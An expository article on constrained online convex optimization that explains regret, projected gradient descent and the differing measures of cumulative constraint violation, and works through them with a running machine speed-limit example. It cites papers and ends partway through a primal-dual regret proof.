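# Cumulative constraint violation bounds in constrained online optimization

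## What is constrained online optimization?

Constrained online optimization is a branch of machine learning theory that studies an algorithm, called the learner, that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision. The learner finds out the loss from each decision, and whether it broke a rule, only after committing to it. Sinha and Vaze (2024), in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, list practical examples: portfolio choice under risk limits, cloud computing with changing demand, advertising under a budget, and path planning for robots. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, add power limits in wireless networks and fairness requirements in recommendation systems.

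Guarantees in constrained online optimization must hold for every sequence of costs, including the worst one, without relying on a forecast. Researchers therefore imagine an adversary who may pick each cost to hurt the learner. Real demand for cloud servers rarely produces such harmful costs, but a guarantee that holds against the adversary also covers milder cases.

### The game

Play lasts for $T$ rounds, and $T$ is called the horizon. Before play starts the learner knows a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible decisions, each of them a number or a list of numbers. Round $t$ then goes as follows:

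1. The learner picks a decision $x_t$ from $\mathcal{X}$.
2. The learner sees the loss function $f_t$, which gives the cost of every possible decision in that round, and pays $f_t(x_t)$.
3. The learner also sees the constraint function $g_t$. If $g_t(x_t)$ is zero or less, the decision satisfied the constraint. If it is positive, the decision broke the constraint by that amount.
4. The learner uses both functions to prepare its next decision.

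In this setting, the learner sees the whole functions $f_t$ and $g_t$. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) contrasts this with bandit feedback, where the learner sees only $g_t(x_t)$, the constraint function's value at the point it played. Knowing all of $g_t$ lets the learner compute how far any decision, including one it never tried, is from the boundary of the set the constraint allows.

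Suppose a machine runs at a speed $x$ between 0 and 1. Faster is better, so the loss is $-x$. The speed must stay at or below 0.5, so the constraint is $g(x) \le 0$ with $g(x) = x - 0.5$. At speed 0.8, the loss is $-0.8$ and the violation is 0.3. The best speed that satisfies the constraint is 0.5, with a loss of $-0.5$ per round. Finding it is trivial if the learner knows the limit in advance, but harder if the learner must choose a speed before seeing the limit.

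Nobody can promise much about this game without some assumptions, and the standard ones restrict the shape of the set and of the functions.

The set $\mathcal{X}$ must be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so it has no holes or dents. It also has a finite diameter $D$, the largest distance between two of its points. For the machine, $\mathcal{X}$ is the interval from 0 to 1, so $D = 1$.

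The functions have to be convex too, which means that a straight line between two points on the graph never runs below the graph. The useful consequence is that the tangent at any point lies below the whole function. In symbols, for any other decision $u$,

$$f_t(x_t) - f_t(u) \le \langle \nabla f_t(x_t),\, x_t - u\rangle ,$$

where $\nabla f_t(x_t)$ is the gradient, the slope of $f_t$ at the point played. So from one local slope the learner gets a bound on how much worse it did than $u$, for every $u$ at once. (Where a function has a kink and no single slope, any line that touches the graph there and stays below it will do. Its slope is a subgradient.)

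Finally, the functions must not be too steep. A function has Lipschitz constant $G$ if moving the decision by some distance changes the function's value by at most $G$ times that distance. The machine's loss and constraint both change by exactly as much as the speed does, so $G = 1$. When $D$ and $G$ are both finite, the losses of two decisions can differ by at most $GD$ in any one round, which limits how much a single round can affect the total.

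### Regret

The learner's total loss is a poor measure of its skill, since an adversary can make every decision expensive. Orabona (2019), in the textbook *Online Learning*, motivates the usual alternative with a guessing game. Someone draws numbers from a fixed distribution, and the player pays the squared error of each guess. Even a player who knew the distribution could do no better than guess its mean every time, and would still pay the variance in each round. The sensible thing to measure is the excess over that unavoidable cost. If one then drops the assumption of a fixed distribution and keeps the comparison with the best single guess, the result is regret:

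$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(f_t(x_t) - f_t(u)\big).$$

Here $u$ is the comparator, a single fixed decision chosen after seeing all the losses. The idea of regret goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, and James Hannan extended it to repeated games in 1957.

Regret bounds are usually $O(\sqrt{T})$, which means that regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{T}$, where the constant may depend on $D$ and $G$ but not on $T$. Such a bound is sublinear because it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the constant is 1, the regret is at most 10 after 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. The bound on average regret tends to zero as $T$ grows, so in the long run the learner does about as well per round as the best fixed decision, or better.

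This is a statement about an average, and other fields seek stronger guarantees. Gibson and Acharya (2025), in *Regret Analysis*, compare it with adaptive control, the branch of engineering that tunes a controller while the controlled system is running. Researchers in that field usually try to prove that the error at each instant goes to zero and that every signal stays within bounds. A sublinear total does not imply this, because occasional bad rounds can still occur at any point in the sequence if they become rare enough.

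### Online gradient descent

A learner that always plays the best decision over the past rounds can fail to get sublinear regret against an adversary. In an example of Orabona's, the decisions run from $-1$ to 1 and the loss in round $t$ is $z_t x$, where $z_1 = -0.5$ and the later values alternate between $+1$ and $-1$, starting with $+1$. The best decision over the past flips from one end of the interval to the other and is always at the wrong end for the next round, so the learner's loss is 1 in every round after the first. Playing 0 throughout would have given a total loss of 0, so the regret after $T$ rounds is at least $T - 3/2$.

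The learner needs to react less violently. Martin Zinkevich's projected online gradient descent, from 2003, does this by taking a small step downhill on the latest loss:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{X}}\big(x_t - \eta\, \nabla f_t(x_t)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{\mathcal{X}}$ is projection, which moves a point outside $\mathcal{X}$ to the nearest point in $\mathcal{X}$. For the machine, projection replaces a speed above 1 with 1 and a speed below 0 with 0.

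The proof that this works is short, and nearly every algorithm for the constrained game reuses some version of it. It tracks the squared distance between the learner's decision and the comparator $u$. Expanding the square after one step, and applying the tangent inequality from above, gives

$$\|x_{t+1}-u\|^2 \le \|x_t-u\|^2 - 2\eta\,\big(f_t(x_t)-f_t(u)\big) + \eta^2 G^2 .$$

Projection causes no trouble, because it never increases the distance to a point inside the set. The inequality ties loss to movement: whenever the learner does much worse than $u$ in some round, its next decision lies closer to $u$, up to a small error of $\eta^2 G^2$. But the squared distance starts at no more than $D^2$ and cannot fall below zero, so the learner can only do much worse than $u$ a limited number of times. Summing over all rounds and dividing by $2\eta$ yields

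$$\text{Regret}_T \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta\, G^2\, T}{2}.$$

A larger step size reduces the first term and increases the second. The first term accounts for the regret from a slow start, so it is large when the steps are tiny. In the machine example, suppose the learner knows the limit, so it projects onto speeds from 0 to 0.5 (a set with diameter 0.5), and starts from a standstill with 100 rounds to play. With a step of 0.05, it reaches the best speed after ten rounds and stays there, and its regret is 2.75. With a step a hundred times smaller, it has only reached a speed of about 0.05 by the end, and its regret is about 47.5.

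The second term accounts for the regret caused by overreacting. The machine's loss never changes, so large steps do no harm there. They do harm when the loss alternates between $x$ and $-x$. Suppose the learner starts at 0. After the first round it steps to $-\eta$, where it incurs a loss of $\eta$ in the second round. Then it steps back to 0, and the cycle repeats. Any fixed decision has a total loss of zero over each pair of rounds, while the learner loses $\eta$ per pair, or $\eta T/2$ in total, which equals the second term when $G = 1$.

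The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at

$$\eta = \frac{D}{G\sqrt{T}}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \text{Regret}_T \le DG\sqrt{T}.$$

A step proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ keeps both terms at order $\sqrt{T}$. With a step proportional to $1/T$, the first term would grow like $T$, and with a constant step, the second would. In the machine example with 100 rounds, the formula gives the step of 0.05 used above and a regret bound of 5, while the actual regret is 2.75.

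This choice requires knowing $T$ in advance. Gibson and Acharya show that shrinking the step each round, with $\eta_t = D/(G\sqrt{t})$, removes this requirement and raises the bound only to $\tfrac{3}{2}DG\sqrt{T}$. Zinkevich's original theorem, as Kim (2022) restates it in *Research Paper Review*, uses the simpler step $1/\sqrt{t}$, which depends on neither $D$ nor $G$. The bound is still of order $\sqrt{T}$, but its constant is roughly $D^2/2 + G^2$ instead of a multiple of $DG$.

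No algorithm can improve on regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for general convex losses. But if every loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as much as some fixed parabola, step sizes proportional to $1/t$ reduce the regret to $O(\log T)$.

### Where the constraints come from

Projected gradient descent never leaves the set it projects onto. A learner that knows all its constraints from the start can therefore include them in $\mathcal{X}$ and never violate them, as the machine did above. This requires knowing the set before each decision and being able to project onto it with little computation. The literature separately studies three settings in which one or both of these requirements may fail.

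In the mildest setting, there is one fixed constraint and the learner knows it. *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (Mahdavi, Jin and Yang, 2011) studies how to reduce computing time in this case. Projecting onto a ball or a box is quick, but projecting onto a complicated set means solving a separate optimization problem in every round. For instance, when the decisions are positive semidefinite matrices, as in some methods for learning a measure of distance from data, each projection requires a full eigendecomposition. To save time, Mahdavi and colleagues let the learner project onto a simple ball around the true set instead, and accept that some decisions will violate the constraint.

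With random constraints the learner has no such choice. Yu, Neely and Wei (2017), in *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints*, assume that each round's constraint function is drawn independently from one distribution, which the learner does not know, and that the learner sees the draw only after deciding. The losses may still vary arbitrarily. Their example is routing traffic over wireless links, whose capacity fluctuates. The constraint then has to hold in expectation, so an acceptable decision can still break it often. Suppose the machine's speed limit is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average limit is 0.5, so a steady speed of 0.5 is acceptable, yet it exceeds the limit in about half the rounds. Some draws may leave no decision that satisfies the constraint, which makes projection impossible in those rounds.

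In the hardest setting, the adversary chooses the constraints as well as the losses. In Sinha and Vaze's version, the adversary can react to everything the learner has done so far, and it reveals both the loss and the constraint after the learner has moved. The machine's limit could now be anywhere between 0.5 and 1 in each round, with no pattern. Sinha and Vaze assume that at least one decision satisfies the constraints of all rounds (here, any speed up to 0.5), and they measure regret against such decisions. When constraints are adversarial, it matters a great deal how demanding the comparator is. Given their assumption, it is enough to study one constraint per round, because a learner facing several can replace them with their maximum, which is also convex and no steeper than the steepest of them.

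### Two quantities to control

When the learner can break constraints, regret alone is no longer a fair measure. If the learner runs the machine at full speed in every round, its loss is $-1$ per round and the comparator's is $-0.5$. Its regret after $T$ rounds is then $-0.5\,T$, which looks excellent, but it has exceeded the limit by 0.5 in every round. If the learner instead leaves the machine off, it never exceeds the limit, but its regret is $0.5\,T$.

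An algorithm for the constrained game therefore has to control both its regret, measured against a comparator that satisfies the constraints, and its total violation. The total violation is the sum over all rounds of the amounts by which $g_t(x_t)$ exceeds zero, although papers differ on whether slack in one round may offset an excess in another. The basic aim is to make both regret and violation grow more slowly than $T$.

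## What does a violation bound count?

Suppose the machine alternates between standing still and running at full speed for 1,000 rounds. The limit is 0.5 throughout, so $g_t(x_t)$ alternates between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The simplest way to total the violation is the signed sum,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(x_t),$$

which is zero here. The regret is also zero, because the machine's average speed equals the comparator's. By these two numbers the learner has done perfectly, yet it broke the limit 500 times, each time by the largest possible amount.

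The clipped sum removes this cancellation by replacing every negative value with zero before adding:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} [g_t(x_t)]_+, \qquad [z]_+ = \max(z, 0).$$

For the alternating machine, the clipped sum is $500 \times 0.5 = 250$. Clipping only discards negative terms, so the clipped sum is never smaller than the signed sum. An upper bound on the clipped sum is therefore also an upper bound on the signed sum, but the reverse does not hold.

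The further below zero the constraint function can go, the more violation one cautious round can cancel in the signed sum. For the machine, one round at a standstill cancels one round at full speed. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Online Convex Optimization with Hard Constraints*, give a more extreme example, in which the constraint function takes the value $-1000$ once and then 1 in each of the next thousand rounds. The running signed sum never rises above zero, but the learner breaks the constraint in every round after the first, and the clipped sum is 1,000.

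Cancellation also occurs in experiments with real algorithms. In *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, Yuan and Lamperski (2018) ran several algorithms on random linear losses in the plane, with the constraint $|x_1| + |x_2| \le 1$. The algorithm of Mahdavi and colleagues swung back and forth across the boundary, so its signed sum stayed very small even though its clipped sum was very high.

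### The largest sum over any interval

Sinha and Vaze use the clipped sum for their main results, but in one part of their paper Sinha and Vaze switch to a measure that allows some cancellation:

$$\max_{I} \sum_{t \in I} g_t(x_t),$$

where $I$ can be any run of consecutive rounds. Suppose the machine stands still for 500 rounds and then runs at full speed for 500. The signed sum is again zero, but the last 500 rounds alone give 250, so the interval measure is 250. Slack from before the interval does not help. For the alternating machine the interval measure is only 0.5, because no run of rounds contains more than one extra fast round. The measure thus forgives an excess that slack soon offsets, and it registers a long build-up.

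The learner can track this quantity with a counter that starts at $Q(0) = 0$ and follows

$$Q(t) = \max\big(Q(t-1) + g_t(x_t),\; 0\big).$$

Violation raises the counter and slack lowers it, but never below zero, so the learner cannot save up slack for later. The counter's highest value equals the interval measure. The same formula describes a queue of jobs at a server, which cannot use today's idle time to serve jobs that arrive tomorrow. The interval measure is then the longest backlog.

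Sinha and Vaze need the weaker measure because they drop the assumption that some decision satisfies every round's constraint. If no decision satisfies the constraint in some rounds, every learner adds to its clipped total in those rounds, though slack in neighbouring rounds may offset these violations. In one version, they assume only that some fixed decision's signed constraint values sum to at most zero over every stretch of $S$ consecutive rounds.

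### The same name for different totals

The names of these measures vary between papers. Yu and colleagues use "cumulative constraint violation" for the signed sum and "hard constraint violation" for the clipped sum. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* uses "cumulative constraint violation" for the clipped sum. Sinha and Vaze use the same phrase, abbreviated to CCV, for both the clipped sum and the interval measure. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) uses the phrase for the signed sum and adds "positive" for the clipped sum.

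This matters when comparing results. Yu and colleagues prove a bound of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ on expected cumulative constraint violation when the constraints are random. The alternating machine would meet any such bound because its signed sum is zero.

What a violation bound counts depends on whether the bracket $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ is inside or outside the sum over rounds. Some papers put it outside, clipping the signed sum once at the end, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) does. This only turns a negative total into zero, so violations in some rounds still cancel against slack in others.

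A similar issue arises when there are several constraints. *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) calls a total over all rounds the "per-round violation", and its formula adds up each round's constraint values before clipping. If the machine exceeds its speed limit by 0.2 but stays 0.3 below a noise limit, that round counts as zero. Sinha and Vaze instead clip each constraint separately and report the largest of the resulting totals.

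### Squared violations

The clipped sum treats one violation of 0.5 and fifty violations of 0.01 alike. Yuan and Lamperski wanted a measure that penalizes large violations more heavily, so they bounded the sum of squares,

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big([g_t(x_t)]_+\big)^2 .$$

The single violation of 0.5 now contributes 0.25, and the fifty small ones contribute 0.005 between them.

A bound on $S$ limits both the size of each violation and the clipped sum. No term in the sum is negative, so no single squared violation can exceed $S$, and no single violation can exceed $\sqrt{S}$. For the clipped sum, write $V$ for its value. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

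$$\left(\frac{V}{T}\right)^2 \le \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad V \le \sqrt{T S}.$$

The two sides are equal when every round has the same violation.

The limit of $\sqrt{S}$ on any single violation is often useless in practice. If $S$ grows like $\sqrt{T}$, this limit grows like $T^{1/4}$, while the assumptions of the game already cap every violation at a constant $F$, which is 0.5 for the machine. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* that this cap also gives a bound in the other direction. Each squared violation is at most $F$ times the violation itself, so $S \le F V$. At equal rates, the clipped bound is therefore stronger, because a clipped bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ implies a squared bound of the same order, whereas a squared bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ implies only a clipped bound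 of order $T^{3/4}$.

Yuan and Lamperski's algorithm is for the same setting as that of Mahdavi and colleagues, with fixed constraints that the learner knows. With a single constraint, the update is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}}\Big(x_t - \eta\,\nabla f_t(x_t) - \frac{[g(x_t)]_+}{\sigma}\,\nabla g(x_t)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is again a simple ball around the allowed set and $\sigma$ is a constant. The first step is ordinary gradient descent on the loss. The second pushes the decision back toward the allowed set in proportion to the current violation, and it vanishes when there is none.

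The distance argument for gradient descent, applied to this update with $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, leads to a single inequality with positive constants $c$ and $C$:

$$\text{Regret}_T + \frac{c}{\eta}\, S \le C\sqrt{T}.$$

Since $S$ cannot be negative, regret is at most $C\sqrt{T}$. To bound $S$, one has to allow for negative regret, as with the machine at full speed. But the learner can gain at most some constant $M$ per round, so regret is at least $-MT$, and

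$$S \le \frac{\eta}{c}\big(C\sqrt{T} + M T\big),$$

which is of order $\sqrt{T}$. The clipped sum is then of order $T^{3/4}$. Mahdavi and colleagues had proved the same rates for regret and the *signed* sum, so Yuan and Lamperski obtained the stricter guarantee at no cost in the rates.

They could not do the same for a tighter bound on signed violation, of order $\sqrt{T}$, that Yu, Neely and Wei proved in 2017. That proof needs a decision that makes the constraint function strictly negative, but a clipped constraint is never negative.

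Changing the step size shifts the balance between loss and violation. With $\eta$ proportional to $T^{-\beta}$, for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, regret is of order $T^{\max(\beta,\,1-\beta)}$, the squared sum of order $T^{1-\beta}$ and the clipped sum of order $T^{1-\beta/2}$. Raising $\beta$ from $1/2$ to $3/4$ lowers the clipped bound from $T^{3/4}$ to $T^{5/8}$ but raises the regret bound from $T^{1/2}$ to $T^{3/4}$. For strongly convex losses, a version with shrinking steps has regret of order $\log T$ and a clipped sum of order $\sqrt{T \log T}$.

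The machine starts at speed 0.5 and runs for 1,000 rounds. With the constants from Yuan and Lamperski's experiments, $\eta$ is about 0.032 and $\sigma$ is 2. In each round the loss pushes the speed up by 0.032, and the penalty pushes it down by half the current excess. These balance at an excess of about 0.063, so the speed settles at about 0.563 and stays above the limit in every round after the first.

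| Behaviour over 1,000 rounds | Regret | Signed sum | Largest interval | Clipped sum | Squared sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 250 | 125 |
| 500 rounds at 0, then 500 at 1 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 | 125 |
| Yuan and Lamperski's algorithm | −63 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 4 |

Yuan and Lamperski's algorithm ranks last by the signed sum and first by the clipped and squared sums. None of these totals shows that it breaks the limit about twice as often as the other two learners, but by a much smaller amount.

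### A bound on each violation

Yuan and Lamperski also bound each violation directly. If there is one constraint whose slope changes gradually, the horizon is long enough, and the learner starts with little or no violation, then every violation is at most of order $T^{-1/6}$.

The unusual exponent comes from comparing the two steps of the update. The step on the loss can raise the constraint function by an amount of order $\eta$, or $T^{-1/2}$. The penalty step lowers it by an amount proportional to the violation $v$ times the squared slope of the constraint. Near the boundary that slope may be small, but convexity guarantees that it is at least proportional to $v$. So the penalty step lowers the constraint function by at least order $v^3$. Once $v^3$ reaches order $T^{-1/2}$, which happens when $v$ is of order $T^{-1/6}$, the penalty step offsets the loss step and the violation stops growing.

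This guarantee holds for every round, which the squared bound alone does not ensure, but halving the guaranteed limit takes 64 times as many rounds. It also does not replace the bound on the total, since $T$ violations of order $T^{-1/6}$ could add up to order $T^{5/6}$. For several constraints, Yuan and Lamperski apply the same result to a smooth function that lies above all of them.

Their experiments mostly favour the method. In a simulation of three power generators under an emissions limit, using ten days of real demand data, the method's violations at each time step were much smaller than those of earlier algorithms. But in a matrix approximation problem, an earlier adaptive algorithm by Jenatton and colleagues had a smaller clipped sum than the method's version for general convex losses.

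### When the learner picks at random

Some learners choose a probability for each action, called a mixed strategy, and then draw an action from those probabilities. One can compute the violation for either the mixed strategy or the drawn action, and the two values can differ greatly.

Suppose the machine has only two settings, off and full speed. Full speed breaks the limit and off wastes the machine, so the best strategy that satisfies the constraint on average is to toss a fair coin each round. Its expected constraint value is

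$$\tfrac12(-0.5) + \tfrac12(0.5) = 0,$$

so the mixed strategy has no violation in any round, clipped or not. But the coin picks full speed in about half the rounds. The clipped sum over the drawn actions is therefore about $T/4$, or 250 after 1,000 rounds, and it grows linearly even though the learner plays the best strategy from the start.

For this reason, Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, clip the expected violation of the mixed strategy. They study the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a finite list of actions. Before clipping, they also average over any randomness in the constraints. Otherwise, running the earlier machine with a random limit of 0.4 or 0.6 at a steady 0.5 would make the clipped total grow linearly, because the machine would exceed the limit by 0.1 in about half the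 rounds.

Their measure rules out cancellation between rounds but still allows cancellation between the actions the learner might draw within one round. The total can therefore be small even when many of the drawn actions violate the constraint. A small total does limit the *signed* sum of violations over the drawn actions, because chance deviations largely cancel. Stradi and colleagues note that this sum exceeds their measure by at most about $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. For the coin-tossing machine, the typical size of the signed sum after 1,000 rounds is $0.5\sqrt{1000}$, or about 16.

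### When should slack count?

The signed sum is the right measure when the requirement concerns an average. In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) consider a wireless transmitter that can raise its power to get more messages through but must keep its average power below a threshold. A burst of high power is acceptable if enough low-power periods offset it.

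Error rates work the same way. In *Online Classification with Specificity Constraints*, Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin (2010) want a classifier that finds as many positive cases as possible while keeping its false-positive rate, the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, below a threshold $\gamma$. Their constraint is signed, and each negative case contributes its error minus $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and yes-or-no answers, a false positive adds 0.95 and a correct rejection subtracts 0.05, so 19 correct rejections offset one false positive. Over 10,000 negative cases, a classifier with exactly the permitted 500 false positives has a signed sum of zero. Its clipped sum would be 475 and would keep growing linearly, even though the classifier meets the requirement.

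Guo and colleagues likewise consider signed sums natural for budget and fairness constraints, but want the clipped sum for safety-critical uses. For the same machine, the right choice depends on the purpose of the limit. A slow day makes up for a fast one if the limit of 0.5 is there to keep a monthly electricity bill down. But if a drive belt may snap above 0.5, stopping the machine afterwards does not repair it. In that case, even the clipped total of a mixed strategy is the wrong measure, because the belt is exposed to the speed the learner actually draws.

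## Why let a learner break constraints, and how does the primal-dual method limit it?

Bounds on total violation for fixed constraints began as a way to save computing time. Mahdavi and colleagues let the learner break a constraint that was known in advance and could have been obeyed, only to avoid slow projections. Temporary violations hurt no one in applications such as learning a measure of distance from data or filling in the missing entries of a matrix.

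Checking a constraint often takes much less computation than projecting onto it. Jenatton, Huang and Archambeau (2015), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Long-term Constraints*, use the example of doubly stochastic matrices, whose entries are nonnegative and whose rows and columns each sum to one. An 8-by-8 matrix must satisfy 96 linear inequalities. Checking them takes a few additions, but projecting means finding the nearest matrix that satisfies all 96.

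In some applications the individual decisions don't even matter. A learner can process a fixed set of training examples one per round and output only the average of its decisions, $\bar{x}$. Since $g$ is convex,

$$g(\bar{x}) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(x_t),$$

so a bound on the signed sum is all that such a learner needs. If the signed sum is of order $T^{3/4}$, the average decision breaks the constraint by at most order $T^{-1/4}$.

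The computation that projection requires is still a concern. In *Projection-free Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, Sarkar, Chakrabartty and colleagues (2026) call projection a major bottleneck and replace it with one linear optimization per round.

The learner can also avoid projection by adding to the loss a barrier function that grows to infinity at the edge of the allowed set. Mahdavi and colleagues note that this can give regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ with no violation. But it requires the matrix of second derivatives, which has a million entries for a decision of 1,000 numbers, and for many sets it is unclear how to construct a suitable barrier efficiently.

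### Why a fixed penalty fails

A simpler idea is to charge the learner for violations. Pick a weight $w$, replace the loss with

$$f_t(x) + w\,[g(x)]_+ ,$$

and run ordinary gradient descent on the result. For the machine with loss $-x$ and limit 0.5, the slope of this function above the limit is $-1 + w$. With $w = 0.5$, going faster still pays, so the machine climbs to full speed and exceeds the limit by 0.5 in every round from then on. With $w = 2$, each step past the limit leads to a step back. The excess is then at most one step size $\eta$ in about half the rounds, or $\eta T/2$ in total, which is of order $\sqrt{T}$ for the usual step size.

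So a fixed weight can work if the learner knows how large it has to be. Theorem 1 of Mahdavi and colleagues states that no fixed weight works for every problem. For any $w$, there are losses and a constraint for which either the regret or the violation grows linearly. For example, $w = 2$ fails if the machine's excess is measured in different units, with $g(x) = (x - 0.5)/4$. The limit is the same, but the penalty now has a slope of only 0.5, which is less than the gain from going faster. The machine therefore runs at full speed again and violates the constraint by 0.125 per round.

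Their own proof covers weights below 1 with a loss and a constraint whose slopes are equal and opposite, as for the original machine. For larger weights, they use a curved loss and assume that the penalty moves the best decision away from the constrained optimum. But a penalty with a kink at the boundary leaves the best decision at the constrained optimum once its weight is large enough, so this part of the proof has a gap. Rescaling the constraint, as above, closes the gap.

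The learner also cannot choose an enormous weight, because that makes the penalized loss steep and increases the regret. For a squared version of the penalty, Mahdavi and colleagues derive a regret bound of order $w\sqrt{T}$ and, for moderate weights, a violation bound of order $T/\sqrt{w}$. With a constant $w$, the violation bound is linear in $T$. A weight of $T^{1/4}$ would make both bounds barely sublinear, with regret of order $T^{3/4}$ and violation of order $T^{7/8}$. They conclude that the weight should depend on how much violation has occurred so far.

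### A price that adjusts itself

Their method treats the weight as a second variable $\lambda \ge 0$, the dual variable, which acts as a price on violation. The decision $x$ is the primal variable, hence the name "primal-dual". The idea comes from rewriting the constrained problem as a contest:

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}}\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x) + \lambda\, g(x).$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the simple ball around the allowed set. If $x$ violates the constraint, maximizing over $\lambda$ makes the total arbitrarily large. If $x$ satisfies the constraint, the maximum occurs when $\lambda g(x)$ is zero, which leaves only the loss. Minimizing this maximum over the ball therefore gives the same value as minimizing the loss over the more complicated allowed set.

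The online version uses one such function per round, with an extra term that discourages high prices. This is the regularized Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}_t(x, \lambda) = f_t(x) + \lambda\, g(x) - \frac{\theta}{2}\lambda^2 .$$

After each round the learner takes a step down this function in $x$ and a step up it in $\lambda$:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}}\big(x_t - \eta\,(\nabla f_t(x_t) + \lambda_t \nabla g(x_t))\big),$$

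$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t + \eta\,(g(x_t) - \theta \lambda_t)\big).$$

The only projections left are onto the ball and onto the nonnegative numbers, and both are trivial. The first update uses the constraint's slope and the second uses its value. Both the slope and the value are necessary because, as Aggarwal (2026) points out in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, adding a constant to a constraint function changes which decisions it allows but not its slope.

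### The machine under a price

For the machine, the allowed speeds from 0 to 1 take the place of the ball. With step size $\eta = 0.1$ and no regularizer ($\theta = 0$), the updates become

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,(1 - \lambda_t), \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + 0.1\,(x_t - 0.5),$$

with the speed kept between 0 and 1 and the price kept at or above zero. Both start at zero.

| Round | Speed | Price | What happens |
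|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Speed reaches the limit |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.15 | Speed reaches its maximum |
| 30 | 1.00 | 1.05 | Price exceeds 1 for the first time |
| 31 | 0.995 | 1.10 | Speed starts to fall |
| 45 | 0.49 | 1.54 | Speed drops below the limit |
| 56 | 0.00 | 1.25 | Machine stops |
| 63 | 0.005 | 0.90 | Speed starts to rise |
| 77 | 0.51 | 0.46 | Speed exceeds the limit again |

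The machine gains 1 per unit of speed, so slowing down is worthwhile only once the multiplier exceeds 1. The multiplier rises by just 0.05 per round even at full speed, so the machine breaks the limit in 38 consecutive rounds, from round 7 to round 44, including 19 at full speed. By round 44, its clipped sum is 15.4 and its signed sum is 13.9. The signed sum is lower because the first few slow rounds contribute negative terms.

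The multiplier is still 1.54 when the speed drops below the limit, so the machine keeps slowing until it stops. It restarts only after the multiplier falls. The cycle repeats about every 64 rounds.

From round 7 on, the price never returns to zero, so it equals 0.1 times the signed sum since that round. A bounded price therefore keeps the signed sum bounded, and in this run the signed sum peaks at about 14 in each swing. A bounded price does not limit the clipped sum, which grows by about 11 with each further swing and reaches 26 after 108 rounds.

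### Why regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ but violation is not

Theorem 4 of Mahdavi and colleagues bounds regret by order $\sqrt{T}$ and the signed sum by order $T^{3/4}$. The proof applies the distance argument for gradient descent to the decision and again to the dual variable. The version here is for a single constraint. Let $u$ be any decision that satisfies it, $D$ the diameter of the ball, $G$ a bound on the slopes of the losses and the constraint, and $F$ a bound on the size of $g$.

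**The decision.** In round $t$ the learner takes a gradient step on $f_t + \lambda_t g$. The distance argument gives

$$f_t(x_t) - f_t(u) + \lambda_t g(x_t) \le \frac{\|x_t - u\|^2 - \|x_{t+1} - u\|^2}{2\eta} + \eta G^2 (1 + \lambda_t^2).$$

The full left side also contains $-\lambda_t g(u)$. Since $u$ satisfies the constraint and $\lambda_t$ is never negative, this term is at least zero and we can drop it. The last term on the right is a problem when $\lambda_t$ is large, because the learner then takes large steps, which cause regret.

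**The price.** The same argument, comparing $\lambda_t$ with an arbitrary fixed price $\lambda \ge 0$, gives

$$(\lambda - \lambda_t)\, g(x_t) - \frac{\theta}{2}(\lambda^2 - \lambda_t^2) \le \frac{(\lambda_t - \lambda)^2 - (\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda)^2}{2\eta} + \eta\,(F^2 + \theta^2 \lambda_t^2).$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels $\lambda_t g(x_t)$. The remaining terms in the learner's own prices are $\frac{\theta}{2}\lambda_t^2$ on the left and $\eta(G^2 + \theta^2)\lambda_t^2$ on the right. With $\theta = 4\eta G^2$ and a small enough step size ($\eta G \le 1/4$), the left term is at least as large as the right, so we can drop both. The regularizer is there to offset the effect of the large steps that a high price causes.

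Adding up all $T$ rounds makes the distances telescope, as they do for ordinary gradient descent. Write $W$ for the signed sum. The result is

$$\text{Regret}_T + \lambda W - \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\Big(\theta T + \frac{1}{\eta}\Big) \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \eta\,(G^2 + F^2)\,T .$$

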